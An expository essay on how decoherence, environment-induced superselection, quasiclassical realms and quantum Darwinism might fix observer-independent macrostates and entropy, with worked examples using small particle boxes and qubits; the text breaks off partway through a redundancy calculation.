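# Decoherence, quasiclassical realms and quantum Darwinism as grounds for observer-independent macrostates

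## Macrostates, coarse-graining and the quantum ideas needed

Physicists use the ideas of decoherence, quantum Darwinism and quasiclassical realms to try to explain how large objects with definite properties arise in a world whose basic laws are quantum. Decoherence is the loss of observable interference between alternatives when information about them leaks into variables that nobody tracks. In quantum Darwinism, proposed by the physicist Wojciech Zurek and his collaborators, a property counts as objective when the environment holds many independent copies of information about it. A quasiclassical realm, a term used by the physicists Murray Gell-Mann and James Hartle, is a set of coarse alternative histories that mostly follow classical equations of motion.

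Decoherence, quasiclassical realms and quantum Darwinism all bear on an older problem from thermodynamics. Physicists describe a gas by its temperature, its pressure and a few other quantities, and they compute its entropy by grouping all the molecular arrangements that share those values. Physicists and philosophers still dispute whether nature or the person describing the gas determines the groups.

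### The entropy of a gas in a box

A gas is shut in a small box inside a larger, empty one, and someone opens the small box. Šafránek, Aguirre and Deutsch (2019), in *Classical dynamical coarse-grained entropy and comparison with the quantum version*, point out that the textbook equilibrium entropy of this gas jumps at the moment of opening and then stays constant, because the formula counts the molecular states available at a given energy in the space open to the gas. The gas still bunched in its corner therefore gets the same entropy as the gas an hour later, evenly spread, even though an engine could in principle extract more work from the bunched gas.

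Boltzmann's entropy avoids this. A microstate specifies the exact position and velocity of every molecule. A coarse-graining keeps only some variables and so groups many microstates together. It divides the space of all microstates into non-overlapping regions called macrostates. A microstate in a region of volume V has Boltzmann entropy S = ln V, in units where Boltzmann's constant is 1. "All molecules in the small box" is a tiny region and "molecules spread through the large box" is an enormous one, so a gas that starts in the tiny region almost always leaves it and stays out. The difference in volume depends on the number of particles, N. According to Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics*, one macrostate (thermal equilibrium) usually fills all but a fraction of roughly 10^(−cN) of the volume at a given energy, where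 c is a positive constant.

Someone must choose the regions before any of this can be done. In Šafránek, Aguirre and Deutsch's definition, an observer chooses them, "guided by some physical motivation". A common choice for a gas is to divide the box into cells and record the average energy, momentum and particle number in each. Gell-Mann and Hartle use this example in *Quasiclassical Coarse Graining and Thermodynamic Entropy*.

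A system of four particles shows how much entropy depends on the choice of coarse-graining. Each particle is in the left half (L) or the right half (R) of a box, which gives 16 microstates. Particles 1 and 2 are red, and particles 3 and 4 are blue. One person counts the particles on the left, another counts the red and blue particles on the left separately, and a third records only whether the arrangement is exactly LLRR. The three descriptions give the following Boltzmann entropies.

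| Microstate | Number on the left | Number on the left, by colour | "Is it LLRR?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLLL | ln 1 = 0 | ln 1 = 0 | ln 15 ≈ 2.71 |
| LLRR | ln 6 ≈ 1.79 | ln 1 = 0 | ln 1 = 0 |
| LRLR | ln 6 ≈ 1.79 | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | ln 15 ≈ 2.71 |

When the system moves from LLRR to LRLR, the particles do the same thing in every column. The describer who only counts finds no change in entropy, but the one who distinguishes colours finds two gases mixing and entropy rising from 0 to 1.39. The perverse partition gives LLLL more entropy than LLRR, whereas counting gives it less.

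Goldstein and colleagues concede that the partition has an "anthropomorphic" element, but consider it mostly harmless because the arbitrariness matters less as the number of particles N grows. That seems right for the exact placement of boundaries between macrostates, but it doesn't hold for the choice of variables. If half the particles are red and all on the left, and the other half are blue and all on the right, the entropy based on counting particles on each side regardless of colour exceeds the entropy based on counting each colour separately by about N ln 2, and this difference grows with N.

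Any set of observables induces a partition, so *What Is a Macrostate?* asks why one partition is better than another. *Definitions and Evolutions of Statistical Entropy for Hamiltonian Systems* (2017) bases the choice of macroscopic variables on space and time scales. *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) had already objected to this kind of answer. It argues that even if there is an objective gap between micro and macro scales, the gap does not explain why coarse-graining position and momentum is good while coarse-graining energy is bad.

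Another answer is to accept that the partition depends on an agent. Wallace (2023), in *Thermodynamics with and without irreversibility*, treats thermodynamics as a theory of what an agent can do to a system, and a coarse-graining as the set of details that the agent's operations are insensitive to. The principle that entropy does not decrease then holds only relative to a coarse-graining, and an agent with finer control can violate it. Wallace argues that other forms of the Second Law, such as the rule that no cyclic process can have turning heat into work as its only effect, hold for every agent, however fine its control.

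### Entropy when the microstate is uncertain

Boltzmann's formula needs the actual microstate, which nobody has for a real gas. Observational entropy needs only probabilities. Let pᵢ be the probability that the system is in macrostate i, and Vᵢ the volume of that macrostate. An observer who cannot tell apart the microstates inside a macrostate gives each of them the probability pᵢ/Vᵢ. The Shannon entropy of a set of probabilities, minus the sum of each times its logarithm, measures how uncertain they leave the outcome. Here it comes to

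S = Σ pᵢ (ln Vᵢ − ln pᵢ).

If one pᵢ equals 1, the formula reduces to Boltzmann's ln Vᵢ. *A brief introduction to observational entropy* (Šafránek, Aguirre and colleagues, 2020) explains that the formula otherwise adds the uncertainty about which macrostate a measurement would find to the average uncertainty about the microstate that would remain afterwards.

Suppose that LLLL and LLRR are equally likely in the four-particle box. Counting particles on the left gives an observational entropy of ½(ln 1 + ln 2) + ½(ln 6 + ln 2) ≈ 1.59, while counting by colour gives ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The colour partition subdivides the counting partition, and *Basics of observational entropy* (2020) states the general rule that refining a coarse-graining never increases the entropy.

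Goldstein and colleagues object to averages of this sort. They imagine an isolated room with a battery-powered heater that is either on or off. After ten minutes the room has either a low entropy S₁ or a high entropy S₃. Someone who gives each case a probability of one half computes (S₁ + S₃)/2 + ln 2, which is not the room's entropy in either case. The objection has more force when the aim is to find the entropy of this particular room than when it is to measure what an observer could still learn about it.

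In fact the formula runs two choices together, and Schindler, Strasberg and colleagues (2025), in *Unification of observational entropy with maximum entropy principles*, pull them apart. Their generalised entropy depends on a measurement M, which defines the macrostates, and on a prior τ, which encodes constraints such as a known average energy:

S = S(τ) − D_M(ρ‖τ).

S(τ) is the information missing before the measurement, and D_M is the information that M would supply about the actual state ρ. The usual observational entropy is the special case in which τ treats all microstates as equally likely. According to Schindler and colleagues, good priors include those that resemble the system's long-run average state under coarse measurements, because entropy tends to grow for them. The user still has to supply M.

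### Quantum states, with two qubits

Quantum mechanics changes the set of states to be partitioned. A qubit, the simplest quantum system, has two basic states, written |0⟩ and |1⟩, and can also be in a superposition, which is a weighted sum of the two. In the two-qubit state (|00⟩ + |10⟩)/√2, the first qubit is in an equal superposition of 0 and 1, and the second is 0. The squares of the weights give the probabilities of the outcomes, here one half each.

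If the qubits interact so that the second flips whenever the first is 1, their state becomes (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. They are now entangled, meaning that neither has a state vector of its own. Ollivier, Poulin and Zurek, in *Environment as a Witness*, use this interaction as the simplest model of a measurement, with one qubit as the system and the other as the apparatus. The interaction correlates the two without producing a definite outcome.

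A density matrix, ρ, is a way of writing quantum states that covers ordinary ignorance as well as superposition. For the entangled pair it is a 4 × 4 table with four non-zero entries, each equal to ½. Two lie on the diagonal and give the probabilities of 00 and 11. The other two connect 00 with 11 and carry the interference between them. If the surroundings come to register which alternative holds, the interference entries in the pair's own density matrix fade towards zero, and what remains is the mixture

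½|00⟩⟨00| + ½|11⟩⟨11|.

This is a small example of decoherence. Measuring 0 or 1 on each qubit cannot distinguish the mixture from the entangled state, because both give matching results every time. Testing each qubit for the superpositions (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2 does distinguish them, because the entangled pair still gives matching results while the mixture gives unrelated ones.

The reduced state describes one part of a system on its own. Physicists obtain it by summing over, or "tracing out", everything else. It is ½|0⟩⟨0| + ½|1⟩⟨1| for either qubit of the entangled pair and for either qubit of the mixture, so someone who holds only one qubit cannot tell which kind of pair it came from.

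Von Neumann entropy, −tr(ρ ln ρ), is the Shannon entropy of the density matrix's eigenvalues. The entangled pair has entropy 0 because its state is completely specified, but each qubit alone has entropy ln 2, or one bit, the most a qubit can have. This is impossible classically, because a classical whole is at least as uncertain as any of its parts. The mixture has one bit of entropy as a whole and one bit in each qubit.

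Mutual information, I = S(A) + S(B) − S(AB), measures how much information two parts carry about each other. It is zero for the original state (|00⟩ + |10⟩)/√2, two bits for the entangled pair and one bit for the mixture. The bit that survives decoherence is ordinary correlation, meaning that if you read one qubit, you know what the other will read. Mutual information also corrects for double counting when entropies are added. If two halves of a gas share a fixed total energy, measuring the energy of one half determines the energy of the other, so adding their entropies counts the same uncertainty twice. Šafránek and colleagues therefore subtract the classical version of I, computed from the measured probabilities.

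Observational entropy carries over to quantum mechanics with small changes. The macrostates become mutually orthogonal subspaces of the space of quantum states, Vᵢ becomes the dimension of a subspace, and pᵢ is the probability that a measurement finds the system in it. Observational entropy is never less than the von Neumann entropy, whatever the coarse-graining. Von Neumann did not think his entropy was the right one for thermodynamics, because it is calculated from the viewpoint of an observer who can carry out every possible measurement. For such an observer, every fully specified state has entropy 0.

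A quantum describer has more freedom than a classical one, who decides only which microstates to group together. The quantum describer also decides which superpositions to treat as the basic alternatives. For example, the entangled pair of qubits has an observational entropy of ln 2 if the macrostates are defined by how many qubits read 1, but 0 if the entangled state is itself one of the macrostates. When two measurements disturb each other, even their order changes the result. Gell-Mann and Hartle observe that in classical physics an exact account always exists in principle, and coarse-graining is a convenience. A closed quantum system has no exact, fully detailed set of histories with consistent probabilities, apart from trivial ones, because the histories interfere. Some coarse-graining is therefore unavoidable, which makes it more pressing to know what selects it.

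### Three senses of "objective"

The proposals that follow all treat the classical world as objective in some sense, but the sense varies among them.

A quantity is *knowledge-independent* if its value does not depend on what any one observer knows. Goldstein and colleagues insist that entropy is knowledge-independent. Heat flows from hot to cold in distant stars and did so before there were people, so an entropy that explains the flow can't be a measure of somebody's ignorance.

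A property is *intersubjective* if many observers can find it out separately and agree. Ollivier and colleagues require that many observers can access the property at the same time, discover it without prior knowledge of the system, and reach consensus without agreeing beforehand on what to measure. *Quantum origins of objectivity* (2013) makes explicit that observers must not perturb the system's state.

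A description is *choice-free* if the physical state and the laws fix it and leave nothing for the describer to decide.

Even in the four-particle box, a quantity can be observer-independent in some of these senses but not others. The colour entropy of LLRR is 0 whether or not anybody looks, so it is knowledge-independent, and everyone who counts by colour can check it and agree. It is not choice-free, because someone decided to count by colour. The reverse is true of the exact microstate of a classical gas, which the physics fixes completely but no group of observers will ever find out. *Observation and Quantum Objectivity* (2012) warns that observers could reach a consensus on a property whether or not the system has it.

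Three proposals are meant to give a choice-free description. In the first, the environment selects the macroscopic variables, because interaction with it is supposed to single out the pointer states, those that it disturbs least. In the second, Gell-Mann and Hartle hold that the most detailed quasiclassical realms are "not a matter of our choice". The third, by the physicist Jess Riedel, defines the branches of the wavefunction by redundant records together with locality in space, as described in *Emergence of outcomes in quantum mechanics* (2019). Quantum Darwinism is meant to establish intersubjectivity, and the theory of natural latents a form of it. Natural latents are variables that make the parts of a system independent of one another and that each part reveals. *Natural Latents* (2025) presents its conditions as necessary and sufficient to guarantee that one agent can translate such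 a variable into another agent's terms.

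## The view that the environment selects the macroscopic variables

Someone describing the four-particle box can group its arrangements by number or by colour, and nothing inside the box rules out either choice. Decoherence theorists hold that an object's interaction with its surroundings singles out certain states of the object, so the describer doesn't have to choose them. The German physicist Dieter Zeh made the first full case for this in 1970, in a paper that *Quantum Decoherence* (2019) credits with founding the field. Zurek developed the mathematics about a decade later.

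### Zeh's argument that no large object is isolated

*On the Interpretation of Measurement in Quantum Theory* (Zeh, 1970) begins with a puzzle about measuring devices. If quantum mechanics applies to the device as well as to the particle it measures, then a particle in a superposition puts the device's pointer into a superposition of positions, but nobody has ever seen a pointer in such a state.

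Some physicists had answered that the interference terms cancel when one averages over the unknown microscopic details of the device. Zeh thought this circular, because the density matrix used in the averaging is already based on the rule that measurements have definite outcomes with specific probabilities. A batch of neutrons with half their spins up and half down along one axis has the same density matrix as a batch prepared in the same way along a perpendicular axis, so the matrix alone doesn't determine which definite states the neutrons are in.

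Zeh himself answered that the device is never isolated. A rotating object with a moment of inertia of 1 g cm² has energy levels only about 10^(−42) electronvolts apart. Two small electric dipoles R centimetres apart interact with an energy of about 10^(−7)/R³ electronvolts. This exceeds the spacing between levels out to about 5 million kilometres, more than ten times the distance to the Moon. An interaction larger than that spacing is enough to correlate the two objects, so Zeh concluded that only the universe as a whole is a closed system.

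Zeh's main example was a sugar molecule, which has left-handed and right-handed forms. Quantum mechanics also allows superpositions of the two, which are the states of definite energy. Chemists find sugar in one handed form or the other, but they find the much smaller ammonia molecule, which also has two mirror-image shapes, in states of definite energy. An isolated sugar molecule would take far longer than the age of the universe to change from one form to the other. In a superposition, however, the two components would interact differently with the surroundings and soon evolve independently. Zeh complained that physicists had always relied on intuition to decide which property of a system is measured "automatically", handedness for sugar but not for ammonia. He proposed to decide this by determining which states remain stable.

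Joos and Zeh (1985), in *The Emergence of Classical Properties Through Interaction with the Environment*, later worked out which interactions with the environment suppress superpositions of sugar's left- and right-handed forms. Sunlight distinguishes the two forms, since sugar solutions rotate its polarisation, but the effect per photon is far too weak to explain why nobody finds the superpositions. Collisions with air molecules are strong enough, because the molecules' wavelengths are so short that they distinguish the two forms almost perfectly.

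### From a superposition to a reduced state

The calculation behind these claims is short. Schlosshauer (2014), in *The quantum-to-classical transition and decoherence*, introduces it with a particle that can pass through either of two slits. Call the two alternatives |s₁⟩ and |s₂⟩, and let the environment start in the state |E₀⟩. Suppose that the interaction leaves each alternative alone but changes the environment:

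|s₁⟩|E₀⟩ → |s₁⟩|E₁⟩ and |s₂⟩|E₀⟩ → |s₂⟩|E₂⟩.

Quantum evolution is linear, meaning that a sum of states evolves into the sum of what each would have become. The superposition α|s₁⟩ + β|s₂⟩ therefore turns into the entangled state

α|s₁⟩|E₁⟩ + β|s₂⟩|E₂⟩.

Tracing out the environment gives the reduced state of the particle:

ρ = |α|² |s₁⟩⟨s₁| + |β|² |s₂⟩⟨s₂| + αβ* ⟨E₂|E₁⟩ |s₁⟩⟨s₂| + α*β ⟨E₁|E₂⟩ |s₂⟩⟨s₁|.

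The last two terms are the off-diagonal ones, which produce the interference, and each contains the overlap ⟨E₂|E₁⟩ of the two environment states. If the environment ends up the same either way, the overlap is 1 and the full interference pattern appears on a screen behind the slits. If the two environment states are perfectly distinguishable, the overlap is 0 and the pattern disappears. For overlaps in between, the pattern is fainter. The pattern fades or disappears even if nobody examines the environment, as long as a measurement of the environment could in principle reveal which slit the particle went through.

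A single photon or air molecule usually distinguishes the alternatives very poorly, but the overlaps multiply. If each of n particles leaves an overlap of 1 − ε, the total overlap is (1 − ε)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−nε). Gell-Mann and Hartle give the example of a dust grain in interstellar space, in a superposition of two positions. Even there, about 10^11 photons of the cosmic background radiation, the microwave glow from the early universe, scatter off the grain every second. If, for illustration, each photon reduced the overlap by one part in a billion, the overlap after one second would be e^(−100), or about 4 × 10^(−44).

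Interference can no longer be observed in the grain alone, but a measurement on the grain and all the scattered photons together could still reveal it. As Joos and Zeh put it, "The interference terms still exist, but they are not *there*," where "there" means the object itself. They argue that the object disturbs its surroundings, which can happen without any noticeable push in return. They reject the common picture in which the surroundings jostle the object and so scramble its state. In their model of scattering without recoil, the object's average position and momentum still obey the classical equations.

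For this reason Schlosshauer distinguishes decoherence from ordinary noise. Noise, such as a fluctuating magnetic field, also makes the off-diagonal terms decay in the average over many runs, but each run keeps its interference, and an experimenter can sometimes reverse this decay by acting on the system alone. To undo decoherence, the experimenter would at least have to measure the environment before and after the interaction.

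### Why the interaction fixes the basis

So far the two slits have served as the alternatives simply because it was natural to write them down. The same entangled state usually allows other choices. Write |+⟩ and |−⟩ for the superpositions (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. Then the entangled pair of qubits from the previous section is

(|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2 = (|++⟩ + |−−⟩)/√2.

If one qubit is the measured system and the other is the apparatus, the left side suggests that the apparatus has recorded 0 or 1, and the right side suggests that it has recorded + or −. The state of the pair doesn't favour either interpretation.

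Zurek's papers of 1981 and 1982 settle the matter by adding the apparatus's own environment. The coupling between the two often has the form H = S ⊗ E, where S is an operator on the apparatus (or on any other system exposed to an environment) and E an operator on the environment. Let |s⟩ be an eigenstate of S with eigenvalue s, which means that applying S only multiplies the state by the number s. If the coupling dominates everything else, then after a time t, in units where ħ = 1,

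|s⟩|E₀⟩ → |s⟩ e^(−isEt)|E₀⟩.

The system remains in |s⟩ and does not become entangled with the environment, which changes in a way that depends on s. If the system is instead in a superposition of eigenstates with different values of s, each eigenstate becomes correlated with a different environment state, and the superposition decoheres. The eigenstates of S are the pointer states, and Zurek calls their selection environment-induced superselection, or einselection.

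The interaction leaves the values of an observable O unchanged if O commutes with the coupling H, written [O, H] = 0, meaning that the order in which the two operators act makes no difference. According to *Understanding the Pointer States* (2015), the coupling of apparatus to environment thereby defines which observable the apparatus measures. In the two-qubit example, an environment that responds to whether the apparatus reads 0 or 1 preserves the correlation between 0s and 1s and destroys the one between + and −.

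This explains why position is so often the stable quantity. The forces between an object and the particles that bounce off it depend on distance, so the coupling commutes with position, and narrow wave packets survive. Zeh suggested a similar explanation for electric charge. States with different charges interact very differently with their surroundings, so nobody observes superpositions of them.

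But a different environment can select a different quantity. When the environment changes slowly compared with the system, it responds only to quantities that stay constant over time. Schlosshauer notes that this usually means energy, so the pointer states are the states of definite energy. For sugar, these are the states that air destroys. The initial conditions matter much less, and *Environment-Induced Decoherence and the Transition From Quantum to Classical* describes the preferred states as nearly independent of how the system and the environment start out.

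The coupling can also group together eigenstates that share an eigenvalue. The environment responds to all of them in the same way, so superpositions among them survive. Suppose the environment of the four-particle box responded only to the number of particles on the left. LLLL and LLRR would decohere from each other, while a superposition of LLRR and LRLR would last, since both have two particles on the left. The counting partition would then follow from the coupling. If the environment also responded to colour, the finer partition would follow instead. The environment of a real gas may well respond to far more than a thermodynamic description keeps, so this doesn't yet recover temperature and pressure.

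### How fast interference disappears

The usual estimate compares two times. The relaxation time τᵣ is how long an object takes to exchange its energy with its surroundings, as when friction brings it to rest. The decoherence time τ_d is how long a superposition of two positions a distance d apart keeps its interference. For a massive object,

τ_d ≈ τᵣ (λ/d)², with λ = ħ/√(2mkT).

Here m is the mass, T the temperature, k Boltzmann's constant, and λ the thermal de Broglie wavelength, which sets the scale on which a warm object shows wave-like behaviour. For a one-gram object at room temperature, λ is about 4 × 10^(−23) metres. For positions 1 cm apart, d/λ is nearly 3 × 10^20 and its square is about 7 × 10^40, which agrees with Schlosshauer's figure of order 10^40. Even if the object took the present age of the universe to relax, about 4 × 10^17 seconds, it would decohere in less than 10^(−23)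 seconds.

That number is hard to take literally, since it is roughly the time light needs to cross a proton. The decoherence rate grows with the square of the distance between two positions because a single collision only partly distinguishes nearby positions, and distinguishes them better the farther apart they are. Once one collision is enough to tell the positions apart, more distance doesn't speed up decoherence, and the collision rate sets the limit. A grain hit by 10^11 photons a second can't lose its interference to those photons in much less than 10^(−11) seconds. Even with this correction, decoherence is still vastly faster than relaxation for a one-gram object in ordinary surroundings.

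Scattering calculations give more usable figures. Joos and Zeh found that interference between positions a small distance d apart fades with time t as e^(−Λtd²), where Λ depends on the object and on what strikes it. *Apparent wave function collapse caused by scattering* lists values of Λ for the cosmic background radiation. The interference fades in about 1/(Λd²), which gives the rough times in the last column below.

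| Object | Λ from background radiation (per cm² per second) | Time to decohere, positions 0.1 mm apart |
|---|---|---|
| Free electron | 10^(−10) | about 3 million years |
| Dust grain, 10 μm | 10^6 | about 0.01 seconds |
| Bowling ball | 10^17 | about 10^(−13) seconds |

How far apart two positions of an object can be and still interfere depends strongly on the object's size and the temperature of its surroundings. Joos and Zeh calculated this distance for a grain after one second. With only background radiation present, it is about 10^(−6) cm for a grain 0.1 mm in radius. For a grain with a radius a thousand times smaller, it is about 10 metres, so the radiation has had almost no effect. Radiation at room temperature reduces the smaller grain's distance to 10^(−6) cm as well, and air molecules usually have a larger effect than radiation. An object therefore has a preferred set of states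 only to a degree that depends on its surroundings.

The model in *Quantum Mechanics in the Light of Quantum Cosmology* (2018) supports the same conclusion, because its decoherence time shortens as the mass grows. Enrico Fermi once asked one of its authors why we don't see Mars in a superposition of positions along its orbit. The paper's answer is that such a superposition would rapidly decohere. In *Reduction of a wave packet in quantum Brownian motion*, Unruh and Zurek reached a similar result by exactly solving a model of an oscillator coupled to a field. They found that coherence can disappear long before the oscillator reaches equilibrium.

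### Ranking states by predictability

The commutation test works when the coupling dominates, but a real object also moves under its own forces. For example, no state of a weight on a spring passes the test exactly if the environment responds to the weight's position. Even a very narrow wave packet, which looks like the ideal pointer state, has a wide range of momenta because of the uncertainty principle. A quarter of an oscillation later, these have turned into a wide range of positions, which the environment distinguishes.

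Zurek also proposed the predictability sieve, which replaces the test with a ranking. One takes a large set of fully specified initial states, lets each evolve under all the forces and couplings at once, and computes how much von Neumann entropy its reduced state gains. The states that gain the least are the best candidates for classical states, because someone who knows the initial state can predict the most about the later one. One can also use purity, tr ρ², instead of entropy. Purity is 1 for a fully specified state and falls as the state becomes mixed.

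The ranking for the oscillator takes only a few lines, using the scattering equation of Joos and Zeh. Let Δx be the spread of a state in position and Δp its spread in momentum. At first the state loses purity at the rate 4Λ(Δx)², so narrow packets do best for an instant. Over a full swing the two spreads keep trading places, and the average loss is proportional to

(Δx)² + (Δp)²/(mω)²,

where ω is the frequency of the oscillator. The uncertainty principle requires ΔxΔp to be at least ħ/2. The sum is then smallest when its two terms are equal and ΔxΔp is exactly ħ/2. States with these spreads are called coherent states. They are compact wave packets that swing back and forth like a classical weight without changing shape.

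In *Coherent States via Decoherence*, Zurek, Habib and Paz (1993) found that coherent states are the ones that survive decoherence when an oscillator is weakly coupled to an environment in thermal equilibrium. These states have both a fairly definite position and a fairly definite momentum, which is striking because the environment responds only to position. Zurek, Habib and Paz describe them as the natural counterparts of classical points in phase space, the space of positions and momenta in which Boltzmann defined his macrostates.

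Schlosshauer reports that, in the standard model of an object subject to friction and thermal noise, different measures of decoherence select the same wave packets, so the result there does not depend on using entropy. The assumption of weak coupling does affect which states are selected, however. *Selection of squeezed states via decoherence* (1999) ranks the states of a damped oscillator by their entropy gain after a long enough time. The states that gain the least are generally squeezed states, which are narrower in one variable and wider in another than coherent states, by an amount that depends on the friction and the noise. Coherent states gain the least when the friction is small compared with the frequency. Whoever applies the sieve must also choose how long to wait before comparing entropies, since an instantaneous comparison would favour the narrowest packets.

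### Watching a superposition decohere

Decoherence in everyday objects is far too fast to observe in progress. *Conceptual issues in quantum cosmology* explains that a precise test must slow decoherence until its timescale is comparable with the system's other timescales, and that an experiment in Paris did this in 1996.

Michel Brune, Serge Haroche and their colleagues trapped a weak microwave field, averaging about three photons, between superconducting mirrors. They then sent a rubidium atom, prepared in a superposition of two highly excited states, through the field. The two states shifted the field's phase by different amounts, so the field ended up in a superposition of two phases, much like a pointer in two positions. They sent a second atom through about 30 to 250 microseconds later. The correlation between the final states of the two atoms showed how much interference remained in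 the field.

The field's energy took about 160 microseconds to leak away. The interference faded faster, especially when the two phases were farther apart, as the theory predicts. The environment was the surroundings into which photons escaped, and even one lost photon carried away some information about the phase. The experiment is good evidence for the mechanism and for its dependence on separation. But a field of three photons is far smaller than a gram of matter, and the argument for large objects relies on extending the same equations to them.

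### The basis and the single outcome

Once the system, the environment and their interaction are specified, einselection determines a basis without anyone choosing it. Zurek (2022), in *Quantum Theory of the Classical*, lists the division of the world into subsystems among the basic postulates of quantum mechanics, and remarks that the measurement problem could not arise in an indivisible universe. Critics reply that choosing the subsystems already introduces the classical world, an objection discussed later.

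There is also a difficulty about probability, close to the one Zeh raised against his predecessors. Reading the reduced state as a list of alternatives with probabilities relies on Born's rule, which says that the squared size of a component gives its probability. Joos and Zeh accept that their derivation of classical properties is only partial for this reason. Zurek (2014), in *Quantum Darwinism, classical reality, and the randomness of quantum jumps*, tries to do without the rule. Suppose that an interaction records which of two states, |u⟩ or |v⟩, a system is in and leaves both unchanged. Quantum evolution preserves overlaps, so

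⟨u|v⟩ = ⟨u|v⟩⟨Aᵤ|Aᵥ⟩,

where |Aᵤ⟩ and |Aᵥ⟩ are the two records. Either the records are identical or ⟨u|v⟩ is zero. Any states that survive being recorded, and that leave records which differ at all, must therefore be orthogonal, and nothing in the argument mentions probability.

Zurek's second argument is about the loss of interference. When the environment's record is perfect, someone acting on the environment alone can undo any change in the relative phase of the system's two components. The phase therefore can't affect anything measurable on the system, because otherwise a distant action could send a signal faster than light. Real records, however, leave a small overlap between the environment's states, and justifying the claim that this overlap is negligible seems to require some notion of probability.

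Neither argument produces a single outcome. The reduced state contains every alternative with its weight, and Zurek says that there is no collapse. One also cannot interpret the state as ignorance of which alternative is real, because decoherence yields improper mixtures. *Quantum Decoherence* distinguishes these, in which entanglement leaves the system with no definite state of its own, from proper mixtures, in which someone prepared one definite state and the observer doesn't know which. No measurement on the system alone can tell the two kinds apart, so the distinction doesn't affect ordinary predictions.

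Zeh accepted this consequence and adopted the physicist Hugh Everett's view that every component of the superposition continues, each with its own version of the observer. He added that stability under interaction determines which components these are. On this view, the result of a measurement is subjective in that it depends on which component the observer belongs to, but objective in that all observers within a component find the same result.

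## The view that redundant records make a property objective

Einselection determines which states of an object last, but it doesn't explain how anyone finds out which of them the object is in. Measuring the wrong observable can change the state. Suppose a qubit is in the pointer state |0⟩ and somebody tests it for the superpositions |+⟩ and |−⟩. The test leaves the qubit in one of those two, so the next person to test it for |0⟩ or |1⟩ gets a random result. People who already know the pointer states can avoid this by measuring only the pointer observable, the quantity whose values distinguish those states. But nobody needs such knowledge to find out the state of a classical object, such as a chair, by looking at it.

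In *Objective properties from subjective quantum states*, Ollivier, Poulin and Zurek attribute the difference to how people get their information. People rarely measure an object directly. They intercept light, or some other part of the environment that has already interacted with the object. The interaction that decoheres the object also leaves information about it in the environment. The central claim of quantum Darwinism is that if many separate parts of the environment carry the same information, many people can learn it without measuring the object directly.

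### Observers read the environment

Blume-Kohout and Zurek (2005), in *Quantum Darwinism*, argue that every physics experiment works in a similar way to reading a printed page, where the reader captures photons that have bounced off the page and infers the text from them. In another of their examples, trillions of scattered photons record which way up a tossed coin landed, so thousands of cameras could each catch a tiny share of them and all show the same face.

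A fragment is a part of the environment that one observer could intercept. The order in which observers measure separate fragments doesn't affect the results, so their measurements can't invalidate one another. Ollivier and colleagues therefore reduce their three requirements for objectivity (simultaneous access, no prior knowledge, and consensus without prior agreement) to the single condition that the environment must contain many complete records of the property. They regard this condition as necessary and sufficient.

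The copies have to be independent. If one person looks at the coin and tells a thousand others, their agreement shows only what that person thinks. Blume-Kohout and Zurek also forbid observers to measure the object itself, since this would add at most one copy and might destroy the state that the other copies describe. Redundancy is the number of fragments that each carry nearly all the information. It measures what observers could learn, so it doesn't depend on what anyone knows. A coin that landed on an uninhabited planet can have as many records as one on Earth.

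According to *Relative States and the Environment* (2007), the environment can reveal only the pointer states it has helped to select. This restriction is supposed to produce consensus among people who never discussed what to measure. *On the Ollivier-Poulin-Zurek definition of objectivity* (2011) objects that they still need to agree on how to read their fragments of the environment, for example by all examining visible light. Whether consensus would amount to objectivity is a separate dispute.

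### How to count the copies

Call the object S and the fragment F, and let H be the von Neumann entropy in bits. The mutual information between them is

I(S:F) = H(S) + H(F) − H(SF).

Blume-Kohout and Zurek divide the environment into N small subsystems, such as single photons, and plot the average of I(S:F) against the number m of subsystems in the fragment. If the environment holds many copies of the information about S, the curve rises steeply to H(S) and then stays almost flat along what they call the classical plateau. An observer who has reached the plateau learns almost nothing new by capturing more of the environment, and only confirms what is already clear.

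The curve can also stay near zero until the observer has about half the environment, then rise sharply. Quantum states can hide information in a way similar to a string of bits that stores an extra bit in its parity, meaning whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Nobody can read that extra bit without the whole string. Blume-Kohout and Zurek found this curve for typical states picked at random, so redundancy is not automatic.

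When system and environment together are in a fully specified state, the right half of the curve mirrors the left. Divide the environment into two pieces, A and B. In such a state any part has the same entropy as everything outside it, so H(SA) = H(B) and H(SB) = H(A). Adding the two mutual informations gives

I(S:A) + I(S:B) = [H(S) + H(A) − H(B)] + [H(S) + H(B) − H(A)] = 2H(S).

If a small piece A already supplies nearly H(S), the large remainder B can supply little more than H(S), so the curve must be flat in between. It reaches 2H(S) only when the observer holds the whole environment. Two separate fragments can never both supply more than H(S), so at most one observer can have the information above the plateau.

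Fragments of equal size average exactly H(S) when they contain half the environment. Unless the records are perfect, smaller fragments contain slightly less, so a strict demand for complete information would allow only two copies, however large the environment. Observers therefore have to tolerate a small deficit δ. Let m_δ be the smallest number of subsystems for which a typical fragment has

I(S:F) ≥ (1 − δ)H(S).

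The redundancy is then R_δ = N/m_δ.

Definitions of redundancy differ in detail. In their longer paper, Ollivier and colleagues count the largest number of separate fragments that can be formed with enough information in each. *Redundancy of einselected information in quantum Darwinism* (Zwolak and Zurek, 2017) compares this maximum with a count based on average fragments, in an environment where most subsystems never interacted with the object. Suppose that 100 qubits each hold a perfect record and are mixed in with a million that hold none. The maximum count is 100. A randomly chosen fragment needs about 23,000 qubits to have a 90% chance of including a good one, which gives a redundancy of about 43. The two counts differ by a factor of ln(1/δ), which is 2.3 for δ = 0.1, and adding more useless qubits doesn't change that factor. The choice of definition therefore hardly affects whether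 a property counts as having many records or only a few.

### An example with 100 environment qubits

Let the system be a qubit in an equal superposition of 0 and 1, and let it interact with 100 environment qubits. Each of these ends in a state |a⟩ if the system is 0 and in a state |b⟩ if the system is 1. The records are imperfect, because |a⟩ and |b⟩ have an overlap of 0.8. The joint state is

(|0⟩|aa…a⟩ + |1⟩|bb…b⟩)/√2.

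Touil, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Eavesdropping on the Decohering Environment*, solve a model of this kind exactly. For a fragment of m qubits the two record states are m copies of |a⟩ and m copies of |b⟩, whose overlap is 0.8^m. The fragment is in one or the other with equal probability, and its density matrix has eigenvalues (1 + 0.8^m)/2 and (1 − 0.8^m)/2. Its entropy is therefore

H(F) = h((1 + 0.8^m)/2),

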